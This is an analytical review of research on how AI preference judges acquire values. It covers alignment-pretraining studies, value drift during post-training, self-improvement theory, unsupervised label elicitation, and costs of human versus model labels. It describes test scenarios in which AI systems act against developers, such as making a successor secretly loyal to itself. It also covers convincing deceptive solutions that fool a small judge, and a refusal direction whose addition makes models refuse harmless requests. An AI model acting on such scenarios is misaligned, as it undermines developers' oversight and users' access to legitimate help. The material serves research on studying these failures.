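Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided the tracing problem by altering the corpus and measuring the result. They tested whether models behave badly partly because people have written so much about AI behaving badly. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the bad action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's.

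The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, a model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of these scenarios, 2,671 had also served as the basis for the synthetic documents. The other 1,503, drawn from textbook chapters, had not. Before any post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

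| Training text | Scenarios behind the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing between two options is close to what a judge model does, so these results are more relevant to preference labels than most. The difference also remained after both models went through identical training on demonstrations and DPO. When then prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the well-behaved examples. Adding those examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

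After post-training, however, the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaving AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. They had enough compute for only one run of each model, and a single AI model wrote all the test questions in the same format, so even the held-out scenarios resemble the training material.

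The largest change came from machine-written text, which made up about 1% of the corpus and shifted these choices by 36 percentage points. This makes the worry about designed corpora a practical one.

### Does the effect last?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI added about 340 million tokens of these documents during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. It then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training, which could have made the comparison less clear.

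The three versions of the model ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, though the differences were smaller. In ordinary chat tests, documents about good and bad AI behavior mostly had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well behaved as no documents. In agent tests, the three versions were about equal on average. One explanation OpenAI offers is that both kinds of document make AI misbehavior a more prominent topic for the model, and that this matters more than whether the behavior they show is good or bad. Geodesic Research, the lab behind the original experiments, now says the method is not a one-size-fits-all solution for models that go through production post-training.

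Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the documents a model trains on can determine how it interprets ambiguous examples later. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

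They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, but in conversation the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. This suggests that asking a judge model about its principles may not be a reliable way to check it.

Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 pairs, whereas 164 examples sufficed here. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most likely reason is that the 164 examples settled exactly the choice that the test measured. Ordinary preference pairs compare emails, explanations and code, and hardly any of them involve a choice between freedom and love.

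### Might a model recognize the documents as fake?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post that its author calls speculative, raises an objection to adding synthetic documents. Models write these stories and articles, and nothing else in the corpus refers to them, so a capable model should be able to spot them. It might then conclude that its developers tried to distort its picture of the world, and act like the familiar character of the child who rebels after learning that their parents lied.

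In the comments, one reader replied that there is no empirical evidence for this and that developers can tell the model what the documents are for. The author agreed that this was worth doing. The reader also cited Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that whether a document's source was reliable had little effect on whether a model absorbed its claims. The author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used 11 billion, and that beliefs implanted this way were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge. Another reader doubted that a model would single these documents out, since developers use synthetic text for many other purposes.

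The idea that models might rebel is guesswork. It is more plausible that they recognize fabricated documents, which would be a problem for measurement even without any resentment. If models treat fabricated documents differently from real ones, adding fabricated documents is a poor way to learn what real ones do. The comparison with filtered text mostly avoids this problem because it only removes documents, so it gives a better estimate of the effect of existing writing about AI. That effect was 14 percentage points on the main scenarios, compared with 36 for the synthetic additions.

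### When values change after pre-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the positions expressed in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models' answers to 550 questions about contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. Training on demonstrations caused most of the shift in these positions, and did so quickly. When Llama 3.2 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

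Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which was known for noncommittal answers. If so, the model's position came from GPT-3.5's post-training rather than from the people in those conversations, who supplied only the questions.

Preference training with UltraFeedback or a set of human-labeled pairs then did little to change the model's positions. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets expressed nearly the same values, so the labels provided little signal for changing those positions. Preference training did change them when Bhatia and colleagues used pairs they had built so that the two responses expressed contrasting values.

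*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a finer-grained study of a single model, Olmo 3 7B, which is open at every stage. The test has 43,960 queries, each of which pits two values against each other, out of 265 values in all. A judge model rated how far each answer favored either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these contests into a ranking. The ranking changed most during instruction-style demonstrations and DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of reasoning demonstrations, and least during reinforcement learning, where the rewards came only from checkable tasks. (*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points to a similar source for Olmo's choices between gambles, where demonstrations seem to account for the difference between its reasoning and chat versions and later stages made no systematic difference.)

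Training on demonstrations made the model favor safety-related values more, and DPO then made it favor them less. Much of this may reflect a change in how readily the model refuses, because many of the answers that count as strongly favoring a safety value are refusals. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, conclude that most of the shift during DPO was a weaker tendency to refuse. They could predict the shifts from the preference data without training on it, by comparing the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected responses with directions that represent each value. The predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of 0.74, though the method was probably picking up refusal as well.

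These results fit with those of Bhatia and colleagues if the responses in Olmo's preference pairs differed in how readily they complied, which seems likely. Even a sensible contrast can have the opposite of its intended effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained Olmo on pairs that preferred the safer response, and the model still became less safe. Both responses were much worse than what Olmo would have written itself, so learning to imitate the better one made its own responses worse.

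### How much is inherited?

The Olmo study can't answer this question alone because it measures change from only one base model. However large that change is, a different base model might have ended up with different judgments. Christian and colleagues compared base models but varied the later training only a little. The missing experiment would combine each of several base models with each of several kinds of post-training, have all the resulting judges label the same realistic pairs, and count how often changing each factor changes a label.

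The closest estimate of pre-training's share of the influence comes from the 2025 paper that introduced exhaustive token search, by five of the same researchers. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten reward models ranked tokens. That figure is for single words, and reward models trained on other data would give a different one. It still makes both extreme positions hard to hold, because 27% is too high if pre-training has no influence on a reward model's judgments and too low if those judgments come mostly from pre-training text.

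A single figure for pre-training's share of the influence may not be very useful, because the share depends so much on the question. The developer's choices take hold quickly where post-training data contains a clear contrast, as it does for refusals, but more of the starting model survives where the data is missing or ambiguous. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits extracted early in Olmo 3's pre-training could still steer the finished assistant, which suggests that some of what survives dates from that early stage.

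Leaving a subject out of the training data only partly protects a model's judgments about it from being changed by training, though. In the Olmo study, training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, although the examples had nothing to do with them. Developers probably have thousands of preference pairs about dangerous requests and few or none about cases like the friend whose airline miles the agent spent, so what people wrote about debts and friendship should have more influence on a judge's label there. But training on an unrelated subject that nobody would think to check may also affect that label.

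## How can a model improve by training on its own judgments?

A model can write two responses and judge which is better, and a developer can then train it on that judgment. The harmlessness training in Constitutional AI worked roughly like this. Such training makes models behave better, even though nobody has told them anything new about what people want. Young asks why the model wrote harmful responses if it had already learned what is harmful, and why its judgments are worth training on if it hadn't.

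Information theory seems to rule the improvement out. Let V stand for the facts about what people value, M for the model, and L for the labels it produces. If the labels depend on V only through the model, the data processing inequality says that

I(L; V) ≤ I(M; V)

where I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. So if the model's training leaves it open whether most people would repay the friend for her airline miles, a million labels from that model won't settle the question.

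The inequality is correct, but it leaves room for a model to improve by training on its own judgments. The constitution, which sets the standard the judge applies, comes from outside the model. The inequality also concerns only how much information is present, not how easy that information is to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play without learning from any human games. The short rules of a game already determine the best moves, so the usual measures wrongly imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

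Training a model on its own judgments about values is only partly like training AlphaZero, which could keep checking its moves against rules that define winning. No such rules define what people want, so the model has to rely on what it learned from the corpus and from later training. More computation can make that learning easier to use, but it can't correct the parts that are wrong.

### Three directions

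Young's latent value hypothesis is that a constitution draws out values the model learned in pre-training but hardly uses in its ordinary writing. Young expresses this in a simple linear model.

When a language model processes a prompt x and a response y, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, h(x, y), which we can shorten to h. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives the dot product, which measures how far the response lies along that direction. Young's model has three directions:

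- v* is the true value direction. The real quality of a response, S, equals h · v* plus a random error, which covers whatever the internal activity doesn't capture.
- w is the generation direction. The logarithm of the probability that the model writes a response equals h · w plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the model tends to write responses that lie far along w.
- v_c is the direction that constitution c activates when the model acts as judge. The judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with h · v_c as each response's score.

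Preference training with the usual penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its score, here exp(h · v_c / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and writing λ for 1/β gives

log P(y | x) after training = h · (w + λv_c) + a term that depends only on the prompt

So training moves the generation direction from w to w + λv_c. A weaker penalty means a larger λ and a larger move.

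Whether the move helps depends on which responses the model was already writing. For small λ, the average h of the model's responses changes by about λΣv_c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h across those responses. It records how much they vary along each direction, and which features tend to occur together. The change in average quality is then approximately

λ(Σv_c) · v*

and training helps if this is positive. If the responses vary equally and independently in all directions, that only requires v_c and v* to be less than 90 degrees apart.

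Otherwise, Σ can reverse the result, because training makes whole responses more or less likely, including features that nobody asked for. Suppose a constitution gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.8, but only honesty counts toward true quality. Suppose also that honesty and warmth each have a standard deviation of one across the model's responses, and a correlation of −0.9 because this model is mostly warm when it flatters people. Average honesty then changes by λ(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8), or −0.12λ, so training would make the model less honest even though the constitution gives honesty a positive weight.

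### A two-dimensional example

Young illustrates the theory in two dimensions, where the first coordinate is safety and the second is everything else. The true value direction is v* = (1, 0). The generation direction is w = (0.10, 0.995). It has length 1, so its alignment with v* (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.10. A good constitution activates the direction v_c = (0.95, 0.31).

With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). Its length is about 1.68, so its alignment with v* is 1.05 / 1.68, or about 0.63. With λ = 5, the alignment would be 0.89. However large λ gets, the alignment can't exceed 0.95, the constitution's own alignment.

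If a bad constitution activates (−0.8, 0.6), the sum is (−0.7, 1.595) and the alignment is about −0.40, so the model now favors unsafe responses. This can happen unintentionally. Young suggests that a constitution asking for "authenticity", or for the assistant not to be preachy, might activate a direction that points away from safety, and recommends testing constitutions by their effects instead of just reading them.

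The low starting value of 0.10 reflects Young's explanation of why models judge better than they write. In pre-training, a model learns to predict all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with values. If a tenth of the corpus is relevant to values, w's alignment with v* should be about 0.10. A constitution, on the other hand, prompts the model about values directly.

According to the paper's abstract, training helps when v_c is better aligned with v* than w is, but the theorem's condition is weaker, so a judge can be worse than the writer and still help somewhat. For example, if w starts with an alignment of 0.9 and v_c has only 0.5, with both on the same side of v*, the new direction's alignment at λ = 1 falls to about 0.73. Average quality still rises if the responses vary equally in all directions, because the new direction is longer, which makes the model choose more decisively.

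### How much can it gain?

Even with a perfect constitution, a judge can't use information that the model's internal activity leaves out. Young uses ρ, the correlation between h · v* and the real quality S, to measure how well the model encodes a value. It equals 1 if the encoding is perfect and 0 if the model doesn't encode the value at all.

When a judge chooses between two responses whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a perfect judge's pick is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, better than a random pick. A judge that can only use h · v* gains ρ times as much, so it falls short of the perfect judge by (1 − ρ)σ/√π. The loss is larger with a worse constitution.

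We can convert ρ into an agreement rate using a standard result for bell curves, which Young doesn't mention. The two judges choose the same response with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| ρ | Loss compared with a perfect judge | Share of the possible gain | Agreement with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06σ | 90% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.28σ | 50% | 67% |

A judge that is right two times in three therefore still captures half of the available gain. The loss grows with the number of responses to choose from. The best of 16 is on average 1.77σ above the mean, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 would lose about 0.88σ.

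More labels don't raise this ceiling, because ρ depends on the judge. Young concludes that a large judge labeling fewer pairs may beat a small judge labeling more, and expects human labels to remain necessary for values the corpus rarely covers. The proof covers only a choice between two responses. For training in general, Young appeals to "standard arguments" without giving them.

### What the theory takes for granted

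The weakest part of the theory is v_c, the direction that the constitution activates. Young explains the gap between judging and writing by assuming that v_c's alignment with v* is close to 1, but that assumption is most of what needed explaining. Young acknowledges that the theory can't predict from a constitution's wording which direction it will activate.

An appendix drops the requirement that values and judgments be linear. Training then helps if the judge's score correlates with true quality across the responses the model writes. This condition is sensible, but it applies to any judge, including a human. The mathematics shows how good judgments affect a model, but the claim that pre-training makes the judgments good is still a hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

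Young relies on earlier findings and reports no new experiments. The most relevant finding is that a single internal direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. When researchers erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The direction also exists in base models, before any safety training. This is good evidence that pre-training can produce a direction related to safety, but weaker evidence about human values, because people often don't want a refusal.

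People also hold several values at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If Σ is equal in all directions, a constitution can improve two values only if it points within 90 degrees of each. When the values are 60 degrees apart, only a third of the directions in their shared plane improve both, and at 120 degrees a sixth do. These fractions don't support Young's claim that most constitutions improve both values when the values are less than 90 degrees apart. Most constitutions will therefore improve both only if their writers are good at choosing a direction that does so.

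The theory fails for qualities where a moderate amount is best, such as formality, assertiveness or detail. If most of a model's responses are too brief, pushing the model toward detail improves its responses on average, but it makes those that were already too long even longer. Young calls this a genuine limitation. A judge could still prefer the right amount of detail, but that preference wouldn't correspond to a single direction. The theorems also describe only small changes in one round of training, and Young leaves open whether the constitution would keep activating the same direction over many rounds.

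### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain self-improvement by the difficulty of finding a good response. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response. Suppose a model starts a math solution with method 1 60% of the time and with method 2 40% of the time. After method 1 it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each full solution has a probability of 6%. After method 2 it writes the same continuation 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. A model that always chose the most likely next token would start with method 1 and miss the 36% solution. In the worst case, finding the most likely response is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently, but calculating the probability of a finished response is easy.

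Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model toward the responses it scores highest itself. In their simplest version, the score is the response's probability. They sampled 50 responses per prompt and trained the model on the most probable one. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, than it had been when always choosing the most likely next token. Its accuracy rose by 12% on a set of logic questions but only 2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These gains are relative, and they are slightly overstated because they use the best point in each training run.

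The method works only if the model already writes the best response reasonably often. If it does so once in 1,000 tries, the method needs at least thousands of samples, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes work with fewer. Drawing more samples can even reduce accuracy, because short responses tend to be more probable and leave less room for reasoning.

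Young presents sharpening as an account of tasks with checkable answers and the latent value hypothesis as its counterpart for values. The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, because the score used in sharpening can also be a judge model's verdict, as Huang and colleagues note. The effect of training depends on what the score measures. If it is the model's own probability, then v_c is the same as w, and training moves w to (1 + λ)w, which makes the model more decisive without changing w's direction. In the two-dimensional example, the model's alignment with v* would stay at 0.10 however long it trained. This can be enough in mathematics, where a model's most likely answer is often correct, but with values the most likely response may be what the developer wants to change, so the constitution has to supply a different direction.

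### Labels from consistency alone

If base models really contain human values, it should be possible to get good preference labels from them without any human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with internal coherence maximization, the search method that Alizadeh and colleagues later applied to moral judgments. It gives a whole set of labels a score:

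U = α × (sum over all examples of log P(label | example, all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

The first part, weighted by the constant α, is high when the labels predict one another, which tends to happen when they all follow one concept. The second part counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without the second part, the search on preference pairs almost always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels very predictable but useless.

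The search keeps a changed label if U rises, and occasionally even if U falls, so that it doesn't get stuck early on.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama base models on the resulting labels and, for comparison, trained the same base models on other labels. The table shows their accuracy on separate test questions.

| Task | Labels from the search | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
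| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 65.2% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 81.9% |
| Correct math solution (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 75.1% |
| Blog post by a man or a woman | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | 77.0% |

The Alpaca row matters most here because it is the only one about preferences. The correct answer was the majority vote of four people. The search beat human labels by 2.5 points, but there were only 2,048 training pairs, each labeled by one person, so random errors had little chance to average out. A larger set of human labels might well close the gap. The accuracy was also low in absolute terms. By the formula above, 68% agreement corresponds to a ρ of about 0.54, although the real value is probably higher because the four voters must have made some errors.

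The untrained base models are a bigger problem for Young's argument, which assumes that asking about a value activates nearly the right direction. When Wen and colleagues asked these models for answers using a carefully optimized prompt, the models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks. As in the tests on moral judgments, a plain question brought out little of what the models had learned, and they needed many labels that fit together to do better. The few worked examples in the Constitutional AI judge's prompt probably helped for the same reason.

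Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the search's accuracy. Models learned less from the resulting labels than from the search's labels, perhaps because the search's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. This fit helps with learning, but it also means the mistakes are systematic.

The researchers then tried the method on a commercial model. They had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 response pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on math and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from people, so this impressive result mainly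 shows that the method can meet the company's existing standard.

Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar for moral judgments. In their Norm Bank test, three of four models did slightly better after training on their own labels than after training on human ones. The method also reduced unequal treatment. The researchers gave the models 8,094 statements about whether particular groups of people have, or should have, particular human rights. The base models got 12% wrong on average and the chat versions 10%, while the labels from the search were wrong for 4%.

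### Why consistency can work, and what it favors

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the supervision in such methods was already present in the pre-trained model's predictions. Searching for consistency means looking for the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. They expect this to work when the model's predictions are close to whatever process produced the right answers. Their main theorem supports using a pre-trained model for this, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and they say it doesn't prove that the approach beats the alternatives.

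One experiment shows why looking at answers together can help. Researchers prompted GPT-5 to write solutions to hard math problems, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher scores. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much solutions to related problems helped the same model predict one another.

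But the most consistent answers aren't necessarily the most popular. Qiu and colleagues illustrate their definition with sauces. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the other 70% evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, so each gets 17.5%. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, even though mayonnaise is the least likely choice for either food on its own.

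This matters little for questions about sauces, but on contested moral questions the labels could follow the largest group with a consistent set of views, even when most people disagree with that group on every question. Under the theory, this result is correct, because the method is supposed to find the most coherent set of labels.

Pushing for coherence can also go too far. In early runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, some searches collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, which Qiu and colleagues think were coherent but wrong. After they changed the method to prevent this, accuracy on grade-school math rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds of search. Individual runs had peaked at 46% on average, around round 20. (Part of that drop is an artifact, since a run's peak is by definition its luckiest round.)

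### When the wanted preference isn't the obvious one

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They imagined a developer who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

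A person given the same instructions would fail too, so this isn't a special weakness of models. But self-generated labels can't supply the missing preference, so someone has to convey that they want the sun, either in the constitution or through examples. Real preferences are rarely this arbitrary, but a company's preferred tone or one family's rules about money may be nearly as hard to guess.

The poem task at least involved no strong competing idea, but other tasks often do. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a method that needs less compute than the consistency search and produces labels about as accurate, along with several methods that read the answer from a model's internal activity. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, almost every method produced labels that matched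 the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2.

These methods tend to find whatever distinction is most prominent to the model, which may not be the one in the instructions. A judge asked which response is kinder could instead label which is more polite, and its labels would still look consistent.

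The methods were also overconfident on questions of value. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with liberal and conservative political claims. They hoped the methods would judge the math confidently and give the political claims middling scores. Every method that worked without correct labels for the task was about as confident on the political claims as on the math. The mixture is artificial, and they didn't test the consistency search, but preference data has the same problem whenever people disagree about which response is better. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers have the most reason to use these methods when they have no trusted labels to check the results against.

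## How do model labels compare with human labels in training?

Where human labels exist, researchers can train one assistant on them and another on model labels, then see which one people prefer. This tests whether model labels can replace human labels better than an agreement rate does, because it measures the trained assistant. The result depends a lot on what else differs between the two training runs and on who judges the assistants.

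### The same pairs with different labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran an early direct comparison at Google. They took public datasets in which people had already labeled pairs of Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue responses and harmless dialogue responses. PaLM 2 Large, which had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, then labeled the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model, with almost everything else the same.

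People then ranked the trained models' responses, with three raters for each set:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Model labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between model labels and human labels was statistically significant. Training on either made the summaries longer, which raters tend to like. After a correction for length, the summaries' win rate against those of the starting model fell to 59% with model labels and 61% with human labels.

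For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They called 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on model labels. Training on model labels gave the better result even though the reward model trained on them was slightly worse at predicting held-out human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, while Google's raters graded the results. Each human label records one person's choice under one set of instructions, so predicting those labels more accurately doesn't guarantee that other people will approve of the results.

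### Does a bigger judge help?

A bigger judge agreed with people more often. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries, and also checked how often each judge chose the same position after they swapped the order of the two responses:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |

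People agree with each other 73–77% of the time on this dataset, according to an earlier estimate, so the large judge seems about as good as a person. This comparison somewhat overstates how good the judge is, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the human labeler had been confident.

Raters preferred the assistant trained on the smallest judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% for the large judge's labels, and after the length correction both figures were 59%. The smallest judge's labels worked this well even though it chose by position more than half the time, probably in part because the researchers asked for each verdict in both orders and averaged the probabilities. A judge that always picks the first response then produces a label near 50–50, which marks the two responses as about equal, so the pair is wasted but doesn't teach the reward model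 a false preference.

Agreement rates are a poor guide to the finished assistant in other ways too. The researchers compared two prompts for the large judge, a short one and one with detailed criteria and step-by-step reasoning. The resulting labels agreed with people's 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, respectively. Despite this small difference, raters preferred the summaries that came from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Yet the reward model trained on the short prompt's labels was better at predicting human choices. The comparison covered only two prompts, so these results are a reason for caution but don't establish a general pattern.

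The researchers also had the smallest judge score responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, as high a rate as with human labels. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and the win rate was 66%. So a model can learn to produce responses people prefer by training on its own judgments, at least when it starts out weak.

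### A small win for human labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, also had people grade the results, and found that human labels worked better. They had a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, already trained on 10,000 demonstrations, generate pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train one assistant on crowdworkers' labels for these pairs and another on GPT-4's. Crowdworkers compared both assistants and the starting model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 805 instructions. The assistant trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the starting model 44%.

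GPT-4's labels produced a bit more than half of the improvement. The five-point gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but not certain. The comparison also favored the human labels, because the same small pool of crowdworkers did both the labeling and the grading. The researchers had picked these workers for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments, and the workers liked long answers. Lee and colleagues found no such gap when different people did the labeling and the grading.

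Another result fits the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased. Dubois and colleagues found that a single label differed from the majority of three 35% of the time for people and 10% for GPT-4, yet the human labels produced the better assistant. Noise alone can do damage, however. When the researchers combined 13 simulated labelers and flipped a quarter of their labels at random, the assistant won only 43% of the time, no better than before preference training.

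### What a fixed budget buys

Both experiments compared equal numbers of human and model labels without accounting for price. Lee and colleagues estimated that in 2023 a human label cost $0.67 and a GPT-4 label $0.06. At those prices, a developer could buy about eleven times as many model labels for the same money, so the practical comparison is between a small set of human-labeled pairs and a much larger set of model-labeled ones.

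*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared model labels with human labels by training three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to give helpful answers or to summarize Reddit posts. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Tülu 3 wrote the conversations and posts, taking on a different persona each time. It then wrote two candidate responses for each. Qwen3 32B judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label.

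A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Nearly all of that paid for the 32 verdicts, although a typical verdict matched the majority about nine times in ten, so a thriftier developer could go lower still. The researchers priced a human pair at $1.30. The budgets therefore bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
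|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

At each budget, they first trained the base model on the preferred responses as demonstrations, then used DPO on the pairs. They scored each trained model by its win rate against the preferred responses in an existing human-labeled test set, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

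Helpfulness gains from synthetic data levelled off after a few hundred dollars. Increasing the budget to $1,000 cut Olmo's win rate from 88% to 79%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, barely changed the helpfulness of any of the three models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

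On summarization, human data never caught up. Olmo and Llama could barely summarize before training, and up to $1,000 of human data hardly changed that. At $13,000 their win rates rose sharply but stayed below the synthetic peak. Qwen already had some ability, and a little human data damaged it:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
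| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Spending $7,800 on this data would only have returned Qwen to its starting performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has, and that rebuilding the skill takes more data.

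On summarization, models trained on 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars, did better than models trained on 10,000 human pairs. Because the amounts of data were close to equal, the lower price of synthetic pairs can't fully explain their advantage.

### How much does a human label cost?

The helpfulness result is much more sensitive to the assumed price. The $1.30 figure comes from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior. The researchers divided the project's labor cost of at least $60,000 by the number of conversations. But those workers wrote whole conversations, which takes longer than choosing between two finished responses.

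Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for labels on their 10,000 instructions, or $0.30 each, at a median wage of $21 an hour. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per label, and each label cost $0.10 to $0.70. The 10,000 human pairs that overtook synthetic data on two models would cost $3,000 at $0.30 each, or $1,000 at $0.10, which equals the largest synthetic budget. They would cost at least $100,000 at the price Lambert gives for expensive labels in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, which is $10 or more each.

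Banerjee and colleagues varied the price of a label only between $1.00 and $1.60 and found that their conclusions held. Over the wider range of prices, the budget at which human data becomes competitive on helpfulness changes by a factor of 100. Cheaper labels may also be worse, and 10,000 careless human labels might not have overtaken the model labels.

### Splitting the money

As a compromise, a developer can buy both human and model labels, but human labels are so much more expensive that an even split of the money gives a very uneven split of the data. On helpfulness, spending 90% of the budget on human labels still produces about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. To get nearly equal numbers, a developer has to spend 99% on human labels.

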